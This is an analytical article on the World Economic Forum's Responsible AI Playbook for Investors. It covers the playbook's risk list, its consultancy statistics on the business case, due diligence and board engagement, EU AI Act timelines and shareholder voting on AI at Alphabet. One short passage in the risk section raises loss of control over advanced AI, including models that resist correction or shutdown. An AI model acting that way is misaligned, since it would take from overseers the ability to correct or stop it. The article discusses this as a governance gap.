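# The World Economic Forum's Responsible AI Playbook for Investors, and investor pressure as a way to govern AI

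## What the playbook is and why it says investors should act

The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* is a guide for pension funds and other large investors who want the companies they invest in to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. The Forum, a Swiss-based organisation that brings together business and political leaders, published it as a white paper in June 2024 with CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money. The playbook's central claim is that large investors can and should use the influence of their capital to spread responsible AI, and that doing so will benefit their own returns.

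The partnership began in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the foreword, Cathy Li of the Forum and Judy Wade of CPP Investments recall that it was still unclear then whether responsible AI mattered much to investors, who were already dealing with climate, diversity and cybersecurity, and that ChatGPT's release settled the question for them. The lead authors were Chris Gillam, a director of operational risk at CPP Investments, and Devendra Jain, who worked on AI and quantum technologies at the Forum. Contributors came from pension funds (CalPERS in California and Ontario Teachers'), sovereign wealth funds (Qatar's fund and Singapore's Temasek), venture firms such as Sequoia and Radical Ventures, and the AI companies Cohere and Credo AI. Another contributor was a director of responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose survey is the source of one of the playbook's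 main figures.

Wade said on the World Economic Forum's podcast, Radio Davos, that many people were watching the developers of large language models, such as OpenAI and Meta, but few were watching the ordinary companies that would use those models. Wade expected much of the benefit and much of the risk to arise in those companies. The playbook is therefore mostly a guide to owning companies that use AI, with less attention to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

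### Definition, roles and steps

Gillam and Jain define responsible AI as designing, building, running and monitoring AI systems so that they empower people and businesses and affect customers and society equitably. This definition is vague, but the playbook makes it more specific with a list of principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: AI should be valid and reliable, safe, fair, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and respectful of privacy. How much each principle matters depends on how the AI is used. Reliability and safety may come first in healthcare, while fairness may come first in hiring. Companies will often have to trade one principle against another, and the playbook gives no rule for doing so. Its executive summary also gives a shorter definition, "honest, helpful and harmless", which is easier to remember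 but would be harder to use in an audit.

Money usually passes from an asset owner to an asset manager before it reaches a company, and the playbook gives each of the three a role in responsible AI. An asset owner is an institution that owns investments for others, such as a pension fund, insurer or sovereign wealth fund. It should tell its managers what it expects on AI and help write common standards, partly because it has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of the people whose money it holds. An asset manager is the firm or team that invests the money, and the playbook counts a pension fund's own investment staff as one. Managers should consider responsible AI when they choose investments and raise it with the companies they hold, known as portfolio companies. Within each company, the board of directors oversees AI strategy and risk, while management writes the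 policies and runs the systems.

A pension fund can thus be three steps removed from the engineers, and the link it depends on most is the board. That link was weak in 2024, when only 15% of large US companies disclosed any board oversight of AI, according to a finding cited by Wade and Gillam in *Why every investor should embrace Responsible AI*.

The playbook advises investors to take three steps. First, they set their own commitments on responsible AI and apply them in-house. Second, they carry out due diligence by examining how the companies and managers in their portfolio handle AI. Third, they practice engagement, which means asking for changes through letters, meetings and other direct contact with companies and managers, as well as regulators and standard-setters.

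### Nine kinds of risk

For the harms that all this should prevent, Gillam and Jain borrow a list from the consultancy McKinsey.

| Group | Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | Privacy violations | A system uses or discloses personal data without permission |
| | Bias and discrimination | A system repeats the prejudices in its training data |
| | Workforce and environmental harm | AI deepens inequality, worsens jobs or damages the environment |
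| Technical and operational | Inaccurate output | False or misleading answers lead to bad decisions |
| | Lack of explainability and accountability | Nobody can explain a result or say who answers for it |
| | Third-party risk | A vendor's AI lacks safeguards, or a company's own secrets leak out |
| Security and legal | Infringement of intellectual property | A system violates copyright, patents or similar rights |
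| | Security threats | Hidden weaknesses give attackers a way in |
| | Incorrect or malicious use | People misjudge a system's limits, or use it for attacks |

The list does not include loss of control over advanced AI, meaning systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. The nearest entry is malicious use, where the danger comes from a person. The playbook calls the list illustrative and non-exhaustive, so the omission does not mean it rejects the risk, and a UBS Asset Management framework later in the playbook does call for shutdown procedures when an AI system goes wrong in unforeseen ways. The gap probably matters little to a fund that mostly owns supermarkets and insurers, but it matters more to a shareholder in a frontier developer. An investor who built a questionnaire from these nine rows would never ask such a company how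 it tests whether its models resist correction.

### The business case

A pension fund cannot spend its members' money on good causes at will, so the playbook has to show that responsible AI benefits investors financially. Gillam and Jain argue that it does so by preventing costly failures, keeping companies clear of fines and lawsuits, and winning customers' trust and therefore revenue. Their argument relies mainly on four figures.

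The most concrete example is a loss of about $881 million in 2021 at Zillow, an American property website. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes at prices its algorithms helped to set, then resold them. Gillam and Jain attribute the loss to models that failed to adjust as the housing market cooled, but the figure covers more than bad predictions. Zillow (2022) reported it as the pre-tax loss of its whole Homes segment, including $64 million of interest, $77 million of share-based pay and $71 million of impairment and restructuring costs. According to GeekWire, write-downs in the second half of the year came to $405 million, which is probably the closest measure of what the mispriced houses cost. The segment had also lost $320 million in 2020.

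The models were not the only thing at fault. BloombergQuint reported that Zillow's management had also cut back human checks on offers so that it could buy houses faster. This supports the playbook's argument, since the playbook wants boards to insist on human oversight. Zillow is good evidence that badly supervised AI can cost shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is only one company, and its losses don't show how much a responsible AI programme would have saved.

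The other three figures come from consultancies. The boldest claim is that AI projects bring in double the profit at companies that manage the technology responsibly and thoroughly. The source, Bain's *Adapting Your Organization for Responsible AI*, qualifies this with "in our experience" and gives no sample or method. Gillam and Jain dropped the qualifier. The claim does seem to rest on a dataset, because Bohsali and Coffman, in *Adapting Responsible AI*, attribute it to an internal Bain exercise called the AA Maturity Assessment 2023. But the claim covers only profit from AI projects, which may be a small part of a company's total. Bain also describes these companies as quick to put AI to use and ready to adopt sophisticated applications, so they would probably earn more from AI regardless of their ethics policies.

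BCG's figure has a clearer origin. For *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, Mills, Singer and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 executives with the journal MIT Sloan Management Review. They found nearly 30% fewer AI failures at companies that put the growth of their responsible AI programme ahead of the growth of their AI. A failure here means an AI system working in an unintended way that affects the company, its staff, its customers or society. Mills told CIO Dive that the figure compares companies that had both mature AI and a leading responsible AI programme with companies that had only mature AI. On the podcast, Wade made the broader claim that anyone who deploys AI responsibly is 30% less likely to have failures.

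The groups behind the 30% figure may also be small. In the survey, 42% of respondents called AI a top strategic priority, and 19% of those had a fully implemented responsible AI programme, which is about 8% of the sample, or 80 in every 1,000 respondents. Nearly a quarter of all respondents reported a failure. At that rate, about 20 people in a group of 80 would report one, and a 30% reduction would lower that to 14. Mills and colleagues do not define their comparison group exactly, so this is only a rough estimate, but if it is close, the 30% figure reflects a difference of about six responses. Their article gives no margin of error.

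The survey also relied on executives to report their own companies' failures. Mills and colleagues concede that companies without a programme may not know when they have had a failure, in which case the survey would undercount their failures and understate the gap. Managers who championed a programme may play down its lapses, which would overstate the gap. The survey cannot show which effect is stronger.

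A second BCG result, that leaders in responsible AI are twice as likely to see business benefits, has a more obvious flaw. Half of the leaders reported better products and services *as a result of* their responsible AI efforts, compared with 19% of the rest. But companies that have made little effort are unlikely to credit it with much improvement.

The fourth figure is that consumer trust explains 31% of the variance in profit margins. PwC's *Translating trust into business reality* derives it from a survey of 4,446 chief executives, and the analysis is not about AI. PwC asked the executives six questions about their customers' behavior, such as how often regular customers update their preferences to get a more tailored service. It combined the answers into an index of customer trust and compared the index, along with industry and company size, with the profit margins that the same executives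 reported for the past 12 months.

Trust accounted for 31%, size for 19% and industry for 50%. Those shares add up to 100%, but no three-variable model of corporate profit explains everything, so the 31% is best read as trust's share of whatever the model explains. If the model explained a fifth of the differences in margins between companies, trust would account for about 6% of them (0.31 × 0.20). PwC's article does not give the model's total, so the real number could be higher or lower. Gillam and Jain present the 31% as a share of the variance in profit margins, which is a much stronger claim. Their argument also depends on a link from responsible AI to trust, which PwC did not test.

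Surveys like these cannot show that responsible practice causes profit. Rich, well-run companies can afford both good AI and a good ethics office, so the two would go together even if neither helped the other. In the BCG and PwC surveys, the same person reported both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The firms that publish the results also have something to sell. Sayed discloses in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* that BCG sponsored the MIT Sloan research, and Bain's *What Is Responsible AI* repeats the link with profit just before inviting readers to learn about the firm's AI consulting. The findings could still be true, but a convincing test would follow the same companies before and after they adopted a programme and have someone outside the company count the failures.

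The playbook is mainly about pressing companies to adopt responsible AI programmes, and the missing proof matters more for that than for choosing between companies. A fund that is choosing can use a correlation. If companies with responsible AI programmes tend to be well managed, a programme is a useful sign of good management. But a fund that presses a badly managed company to adopt one gains only if the programme itself benefits the company.

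Gillam and Jain write early on that business leaders "overwhelmingly agree" that the long-term benefits of responsible AI outweigh its initial cost. But in their chapter on hurdles, they admit that the business case "is not acknowledged in all circles" and ask for better guidance on it. In response, they offer a 2023 framework by Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues at IBM and Notre Dame, which sorts the returns on AI ethics into three types. Some are direct, such as cost savings, new revenue or cheaper capital. Others come slowly through reputation. The last type is what finance calls a real option, where a company pays now for a capability, such as one in risk assessment, that gives it cheaper choices later. The framework is useful for showing a finance director where to look for returns, but it doesn't estimate their size.

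Somewhat better evidence has appeared since. PwC's *How companies can compete on trust* (2026) compares public companies by how much concern stakeholders had raised about them over AI safety, data privacy, transparency or climate. Over 12 months, the companies with the fewest concerns returned an average of nine percentage points more to shareholders than those with the most. Shareholder returns are a firmer measure than an executive's own account of profit margins. But AI is only one of several topics covered, and a falling share price could have led stakeholders to raise concerns, rather than the reverse.

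### Acting before the law does

In mid-2024 AI law was still taking shape in most regions, and Gillam and Jain saw a chance for investors to promote self-governance in the meantime. They argued that companies that moved early would lower their legal risk, save money and help to shape the rules. Their main example of upcoming regulation was the European Union's AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wade was more cautious in the interview and wanted investors to stay in line with regulation, not ahead of it.

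The gap has since closed in some places and widened in others. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, on 2 December 2026. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which affect frontier developers most directly, have applied since August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), most of the remaining rules took effect in August 2026, when enforcement also began.

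The rules that matter most to the ordinary companies Wade had in mind are those for high-risk systems. They cover software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or marks exams, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

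The legislators blamed the delay partly on a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

For a fund that owns European banks or recruiters, the gap Gillam and Jain described in 2024 will therefore last at least another year. The delay also weakens their claim that companies save money by acting early. A company that prepared for August 2026 because its investors urged it to has paid for compliance more than a year earlier than required, and may have to redo part of the work once the standards come out.

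## Carrying out the three steps

### Step 1: the investor's own principles

An investor writes down its principles and priorities for AI, including what it will not fund, before asking anything of a company. The World Economic Forum's playbook has no sample list of exclusions, so each investor must draft its own. CPP Investments lists the responsible sourcing and deployment of AI as a principle in its sustainable investing policy, but that is too broad for a deal team to work out which investments to turn down. An exclusion is probably clearest when it names a use of AI, such as identifying passers-by from their faces. A ban on whole industries would miss a retailer that had bought software to do this.

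The investor should also govern the AI it uses, with clear policies and people responsible for each system. This matters more than it did in 2024. According to Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*, the managers of Norway's $2.1 trillion fund now use large language models to screen every company they own. If a model overlooks a lawsuit or invents one, the fund could spend its time on the wrong company, so it needs the kind of testing and human checks that it asks of others. Staff who have tested their own screening model will also find it easier to tell whether a company has tested its products.

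### Step 2: choosing where to look

A large fund can own thousands of companies, too many to examine closely. Gillam and Jain suggest starting where AI drives core revenue, where companies use it in high-risk areas, where regulation is heavy, or where adoption is high. They also see an opportunity in companies that have barely adopted AI, because an investor can help them build in responsible practice from the start. Nearly every company fits one of these descriptions, so the investor still has to rank them. Technology companies are not always the riskiest holdings. ILPA, an association of investors in private funds, warns in its *Responsible AI Quick Guide for Asset Owners* (2023) that AI risks also arise in manufacturing, where companies use AI for automation.

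To help with ranking, the playbook includes a chart by Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. The chart sorts sectors by how risky their AI systems are and how widely they have adopted AI. Credo AI sees the strongest case for responsible AI in sectors such as healthcare, finance, communication services and industrials, where a failure could cause deaths or harm people's health or finances. It places information technology among the sectors with high adoption but lower risk because, it says, these companies mostly use AI to run their operations efficiently or to provide non-critical services.

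That placement could mislead an investor, because it reflects the AI the sector uses but not the AI it sells. Microsoft is usually classified as an information technology company, and many industries use its Copilot assistant. A flaw in such a product could affect hospitals and banks at the same time. A fund that followed the chart would question the bank before questioning the bank's supplier. The fund would do better to treat companies that sell AI as a separate group and examine them early.

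The chart also draws on Credo AI's own customers, so it partly reflects which sectors buy governance software. A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity got a different ranking when they rated 27 uses of AI in nine sectors (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating ESG and AI*). Energy was the sector where AI mattered most to investors, and telecommunications was the one where it mattered least. They also found that uses in information technology affected all nine of their environmental and social topics, from carbon emissions to human rights.

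When two reasonable methods disagree this much, the sector is a poor guide. Credo AI itself points out that hiring tools and content generators are used across industries. A fund could instead start from how AI is used, for example by looking for every holding that uses it to choose employees, whatever the company's sector.

### Scoring the risks

Once a fund has a shortlist, it must decide which threats are serious. Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in AI, has published a tool for this called Responsible AI for Startups. The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* reported its launch ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Morris and Rosenberg's *Underwriting Responsible AI* describes the tool as a risk register, a list that scores each threat by its likelihood and the size of its consequences. It covers social and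 ethical, regulatory and technical threats, and suggests ways to reduce them. Those suggestions can affect the deal, since an investor may want to make sure that the start-up has money for the necessary tests.

In this invented example, a fund owns a hospital software company and a recruitment firm. An analyst rates the main threat at each company from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for magnitude, then multiplies the two numbers, as in many risk registers.

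| Invented holding | Threat | Likelihood | Magnitude | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software company | AI ranks a critically ill patient as non-urgent | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Recruitment firm | AI unfairly rejects older applicants | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The fund would examine the recruitment firm first. But if a colleague rated the likelihood of harm at the hospital software company as 3 instead of 2, that company's score would rise to 15 and it would come first. One extra point of likelihood adds five points to the hospital company's score but only three to the recruiter's, so the ranking is most sensitive to guesses about how likely the worst harms are.

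Those guesses are especially weak for young companies. *A Simple Scenario-based Qualitative Model for Assessing Start-up* notes that start-ups lack the information for a reliable likelihood scale. The analyst could use a range instead of a single number. With a likelihood of 2 to 3, the hospital company would score between 10 and 15, a range that includes the recruiter's 12, so the fund should look at both. This fits Morris and Rosenberg's advice that the scores should support an investment committee's thinking rather than act as a checklist.

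A single score also combines how dangerous a system is with how well the company controls it. The consultancy TechBetter keeps them apart in a guidebook for venture investors that the playbook recommends. Its process has five stages:

1. Assess whether the company poses AI risks.
2. Rate its regulatory risk and the risk of conflict with the investor's values.
3. Assess how mature its responsible AI practices are.
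4. Decide whether the company is eligible for investment.
5. Define the support it will get after the investment.

The second step only works if the investor has already written down its values in the first. The third step could change the result in the invented example. If doctors check every ranking the hospital software produces but nobody checks the recruiter's rejections, the recruiter may need more attention even if its score is lower.

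### Step 3: what to ask a board

Gillam and Jain set out what investors can ask of company boards. Their requests cover five subjects.

| Subject | What to ask for | Tools and examples in the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt and publish principles for responsible AI | BMW, Novartis and Telefónica have published theirs |
| Policies | Follow recognised frameworks and standards | The US AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
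| Responsibilities | Show that the board understands AI, define who does what, and put AI on the board's agenda | The Open Compliance and Ethics Group offers guidance on questions for boards |
| Disclosure | Commit publicly to responsible AI, and explain the data and how the company trains its models | Model cards, which are short documents describing a model |
| Audit | Have independent auditors check AI systems and risk management | AI Verify, a testing tool, and DecodingTrust, which tests language models |

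A board will probably agree more readily to publish principles than to commission an independent audit, which costs more and may expose faults. A good early request is for an inventory of the company's AI uses, which is one of the things the playbook suggests measuring. A company cannot assess systems it doesn't know it has, and an investor needs no technical training to see that the inventory is missing.

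An investor has more bargaining power before it hands over the money. Radical Ventures uses that power by including a clause in its term sheets (outlines of proposed deals) that asks companies to work with it on responsible AI guidelines.

The largest investor in the playbook's case studies is Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund. Tangen and Ihenacho, its chief executive and head of governance, describe its three expectations of companies in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. Boards should be accountable for AI and have expertise in proportion to the company's exposure to it. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should tell people when they are dealing with AI. They should also manage risks to people and society as well as to the business, with extra controls on the most dangerous systems. Tangen and Ihenacho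 also want independent verification and regular audits, which the playbook's summary of their view leaves out.

The fund sent letters with this view to more than 60 boards. These were a small fraction of its companies but among its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). In the same article, a fund official says any board should be able to answer questions such as what its AI policy is, whether the company is high or low risk, and where customers encounter its AI.

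A letter alone is easy to ignore. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sustainability due diligence*, the fund sets a clear objective for each dialogue, such as a better policy or more disclosure, and can escalate by voting against directors. The objective lets the fund check later whether anything has changed. But Gillam and Jain do not report what the 60 boards did in response.

UBS Asset Management examines the company in more detail, using a model that divides it into three layers. The group layer sets principles and policies for the whole company. Business lines, such as human resources or finance, apply them in their own work. The bottom layer consists of the individual AI systems, which staff test and monitor. At each layer, UBS asks how the company handles risks it already knows, risks it can expect but not yet measure, and complete surprises. At the bottom layer, handling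 a known risk means testing the system before launch, and handling a surprise means quickly rolling the system back or shutting it down.

In its talks with companies, UBS often found a "missing link": feedback from employees and customers did not reach the people who set policy. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong information about fees. The call centre hears the complaints first, but the board may still believe the system works. An investor can look for this problem by asking the board when a complaint last led the company to change an AI system.

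Some evidence suggests that such talks can change a company's formal rules. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee describe engagements by SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that represents investors. They say its talks contributed to decisions by two software companies, Open Text and Lightspeed Commerce, to add AI risks to the written duties of board committees. This is SHARE's account of its own success, and adding a written duty doesn't show that directors carry it out. Investors could sensibly ask each company next to report what its committee discussed over the following year.

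### Asking outside fund managers

Many pension funds leave some or all of these conversations to outside managers. The playbook lists questions to put to them, which an asset owner could condense as follows:

- What expertise does the manager have in AI, both as a risk and as a source of value?
- Do its investment strategy and written policies cover responsible AI?
- Which AI risks does it consider most important, and how does it look for them before and after investing?
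- How does it make sure that its companies follow responsible practices, and what does it measure?

The last question is probably the most revealing, because a manager can answer the others by describing its intentions. A manager that measures companies' performance should be able to name some that did badly and say how it responded.

Asset owners can also put their expectations into the contract. Gillam and Jain point to a model mandate from the International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body, that shows how to write stewardship goals into an investment management agreement. The mandate doesn't mention AI, so the owner would have to add its own terms. It could, for example, require the manager to report each year on the most serious AI risks in the portfolio and on its engagement with the companies concerned.

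A voluntary pledge requires less of the manager. The university endowments of Princeton and Oxford encourage their venture capital managers to sign the commitments of Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of founders and investors. Sherry reports in *5 steps your business needs to take to build a responsible AI* that 35 venture firms have promised to consider the coalition's protocol in due diligence and to encourage their companies to adopt it. Because the pledge is voluntary, an endowment has little recourse if a manager signs it and then does nothing.

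This is the least developed part of the playbook. Gillam and Jain admit they found few public examples of asset owners engaging with outside managers on responsible AI, and no public examples of managers reporting on how well their portfolios comply. Their case study, from Manulife Investment Management, describes work at an early stage. In 2023 Manulife's private equity and credit group joined roundtables, contributed to research and added a theme on the digital economy to its annual questionnaire for fund managers and companies. It planned to engage more closely with selected managers in 2024.

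### How the work goes wrong

The most common failure is to accept a company's principles as proof of its practice. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) analysed public information from nearly 3,000 companies. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that nearly half had an AI strategy and that 71%, presumably of those strategies, included ethical principles. Yet 72% of companies conducted no AI impact assessments, according to Thomson Reuters, and fewer than one in ten assessed effects on ethics or human rights.

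Those last two figures may be too bleak, because companies do not publish everything they do. Perera, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG*, interviewed 28 listed companies and found that 40% had internal policies on responsible AI but only 10% had published them. If the same pattern holds for impact assessments, many more companies carry them out than disclose them. However, Perera and colleagues had invited more than 100 companies, and those that declined often said that their programmes were immature. The study also did not check the companies' answers against practice.

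Investors who read only published documents may trust a company that ignores its own published principles, or underrate one that has good controls but says little about them. They also need to ask companies for evidence in private.

Asking for evidence can turn into box-ticking. Gillam and Jain warn against this, but they also suggest judging a company's oversight process while better measures of AI risk develop. This is practical because an investor can check whether almost any company has a process, but a company could assess every AI system and never change one as a result. The investor should therefore ask for an example of a system that the company delayed, altered or dropped after an assessment. A company with dozens of AI projects and no such example probably treats its assessments as a formality.

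Makinde and Lee recommend a framework by Işık and Goswami of the business school IMD, and investors could draw other questions of this kind from it. Işık and Goswami call on companies to give each project an owner responsible for its ethics, build ethical checks into everyday procedures and reward responsible behavior. An investor might ask whether a product manager who postpones a launch for safety reasons would lose a bonus.

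These questions help only if both sides understand the answers. Lee and colleagues found that 42% of the companies in the same set of interviews had at least one director with strong AI capability. The Norwegian fund's official told Cyprus Mail that a board does not need a single AI expert, but that the directors as a group must understand how the company uses AI. That seems the better test, because if a board relies on one expert, the other directors may stop asking questions.

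Investors have the same weakness. Gillam and Jain concede that asset owners may struggle to set clear expectations. When the non-profit Project Liberty released a newer toolkit, Paul Fehlinger of the group said in *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* that AI was moving faster than existing due diligence in venture capital. An investor without expertise will tend to ask for what it can recognise, usually policies and committees.

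### Does the playbook offer enough tools?

Lee and colleagues criticise the playbook for concentrating on the engagement process "without providing tangible tools for investors to work with". They offer their own three-part ESG-AI framework as an alternative. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the categories many investors already use to assess companies.

The first part rates uses of AI by sector. It adds up scores for regulatory risk, the number of environmental and social topics the use affects, and whether its effects could spread beyond one industry. An investor can do this without contacting the company.

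The second part checks for ten signs of good governance, such as a public policy, a board committee responsible for AI, and internal reporting of incidents. Each sign is worth one point. A score of eight or more is high, four to seven is medium, and three or less is low.

The last part is a set of 42 questions under eight ethical principles. The investor scores each answer from 0 to 5 and averages the scores for each principle. An average of 4.5 or more counts as strong, 3 to 4.5 as moderate, 1.5 to 3 as weak, and anything lower as unacceptable. The investor can overrule the result.

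These thresholds are the main thing the playbook lacks. Gillam and Jain tell an investor what to ask, but not how good an answer has to be. With the ESG-AI framework, two analysts can score the same company and see where they disagree.

But the scale measures disclosure, not conduct. A company gets 0 if it provides no evidence and 5 if its disclosure is so complete that the investor needs nothing more. Averages can also hide a serious gap. A company that scored 5 on four questions under a principle and 0 on a fifth, about reporting serious incidents, would average 4 and count as moderate. An investor should therefore look at every zero before the average.

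The criticism of the playbook is also only partly fair. The playbook does link to practical tools, including Radical Ventures' open-source register, TechBetter's guidebook and a due diligence toolkit from the Data & Trust Alliance. Lee and colleagues also say it leaves out the principle of accountability, but the playbook's definition of responsible AI includes it.

Most of those linked tools, however, suit investors who are about to buy a stake and can demand documents first. A pension fund that owns 1% of a listed company has to rely on public information and occasional meetings. The criticism is stronger for such a fund, and the ESG-AI framework suits it better. CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* includes templates for investors in shares.

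There is little evidence yet that the framework improves investors' decisions. Lee and colleagues point to workshops with investors, positive comments and about 100 downloads of the toolkit in its first week. Alphinity's *One Year On* describes how using the framework led to conversations with companies, but Alphinity helped design it. A better test would be whether companies with low scores later had more AI failures than companies with high scores.

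## Voting on AI and reading the result

When letters and meetings fail, an investor can vote against the board's wishes at the company's annual meeting. The playbook leaves voting tactics to other guides, but votes are the most public form of investor pressure and one of the few that outsiders can measure.

### How the votes work

In the United States, a shareholder can put a request on a company's ballot under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. A stake as small as $2,000 is enough if held for three years. The company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the meeting, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it.

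The company can leave a proposal out on certain grounds, for example that it has already done what was proposed. It can also leave a proposal out if the latest vote on the same subject drew too little support. The minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three or more times.

Most AI proposals are requests for a report or a policy. The vote is usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority, but directors can lose votes later if it does. Under CPP Investments' *Proxy Voting Principles and Guidelines* (2024), the fund will consider voting against the whole board if the board neither acts on a majority vote nor gives a good reason.

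Investors withdraw many proposals before a vote because the company makes concessions. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Corporate Governance and Responsible Investment*, the city's pension funds submitted proposals to 27 companies in fiscal 2025 and withdrew 16 after the companies agreed to take steps. These figures cover proposals on all topics, but if AI proposals follow the same pattern, the ones that reach a vote are those that boards were least willing to accept.

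A vote against a director is stronger because the director can lose their seat. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). But the ballot has no space for reasons, so an investor who opposes a committee chair over AI has to tell the board why. Otherwise, the directors may think the complaint is about pay.

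### Who has a policy on AI votes

Few large investors have said in advance what would make them vote against a director over AI. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (February 2026), a survey by Majority Action, a US group that campaigns for board accountability, found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds. Two smaller American funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's, did have AI policies, as did Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers.

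New voting policies soon qualified that finding. *2026 Policy Updates from Key Investors* (Kumar, Chang and McGowan, 2026) reports that New York State's pension fund added AI to its voting policy for 2026 and will support proposals for AI transparency reports or responsible AI policies. The fund manages $273 billion and has also pressed Amazon, Meta and others to explain job cuts they attribute to AI, according to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026). In April, CalPERS, the Californian fund that contributed to the playbook, added a short policy on directors, which is reproduced in *Voting Guidelines* (Ervine, 2026).

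| Investor | When it may vote against directors over AI |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, and the board's oversight, response or disclosure falls short |
| Vermont | Poor oversight or management of AI has materially affected shareholders |
| Railpen | There is evidence of both egregious social impact and inadequate governance |
| CalPERS | There is evidence of failed or insufficient oversight of AI risks |

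San Francisco and Vermont act only after shareholders have been harmed, so a board with no oversight of AI could keep their votes until something went wrong. Railpen also waits for harm, but it counts harm to society. Only the CalPERS policy lets the fund act on weak oversight alone, which makes it the most useful of the four for prevention. But under that policy CalPERS only "may" withhold votes, so a board can't be sure what to expect.

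CPP Investments, the playbook's co-publisher, has no comparable policy, even though it counts responsible AI as a sustainability factor in its *Approach to Sustainability*. Its voting guidelines, as revised in May 2025, do not mention AI. They allow votes against directors when a board neglects a material sustainability factor, so the fund could use them against a board that neglected AI, but they do not define what counts as neglect.

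The fund is much more specific about climate. In countries with a national commitment under the Paris Agreement, a board fails the fund's test if the company reports no figures for emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys. CPP Investments' *2025 Proxy Voting Report* (2025) counts 264 companies where the fund opposed the chair of the risk committee, or an equivalent director, over climate. The report covers climate, executive pay, board elections and diversity, but not AI. A similar test for AI could be whether the company has named a board committee responsible for it.

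CPP Investments posts its votes before each meeting, so anyone can look up its position on an AI proposal. It assesses each proposal by asking whether the issue is material, whether the company's disclosure or practice needs to improve, and whether the proposal is too prescriptive. A request for a report would probably do better on those tests than one that tells the board how to organise itself.

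### What the votes show

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026. The averages include founders' votes, so they understate support among other investors.

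Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own only about 6% of all Alphabet shares but nearly 90% of Class B. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts their combined voting power at 52.7%, while Glass Lewis puts it at 52.9%.

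To see what the other shareholders wanted, an investor can calculate independent support, the share of votes in favour after the votes of founders and other insiders are removed. The most popular AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026 asked for a report on the risks of using outside data improperly to build AI. Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) records 1.511 billion votes for it and 10.807 billion against, which is 12.3% support. Page and Brin hold 7.480 billion votes. If both voted against, the other shareholders cast 3.327 billion votes against:

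1.511 ÷ (1.511 + 3.327) = 31%

Alphabet does not publish how its founders voted, but the totals show that both almost certainly voted against. Brin, who has the smaller holding, has 3.589 billion votes. The votes in favour, abstentions and uncast votes add up to only 3.375 billion, which is too few to include either founder's whole holding.

A quicker calculation from the meeting's published turnout of 91.3% gives about 29%, which is too low because that turnout includes 580 million broker non-votes. These shares count as present at the meeting, but brokers could not vote them on this item because the owners gave no instructions.

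Removing every Class B share, not just the founders', raises the figure to 38%. This assumes that the other Class B holders also voted against. They have about 878 million votes, few enough to have gone either way, so 31% is the firmer estimate. The same method gives these results for other proposals at the meeting:

| Alphabet proposal, June 2026 | Support as counted | Without the founders | Without any Class B |
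|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.2% | 79% | 96% |
| Report on data used for AI | 12.3% | 31% | 38% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 24% | 29% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 10% | 12% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |

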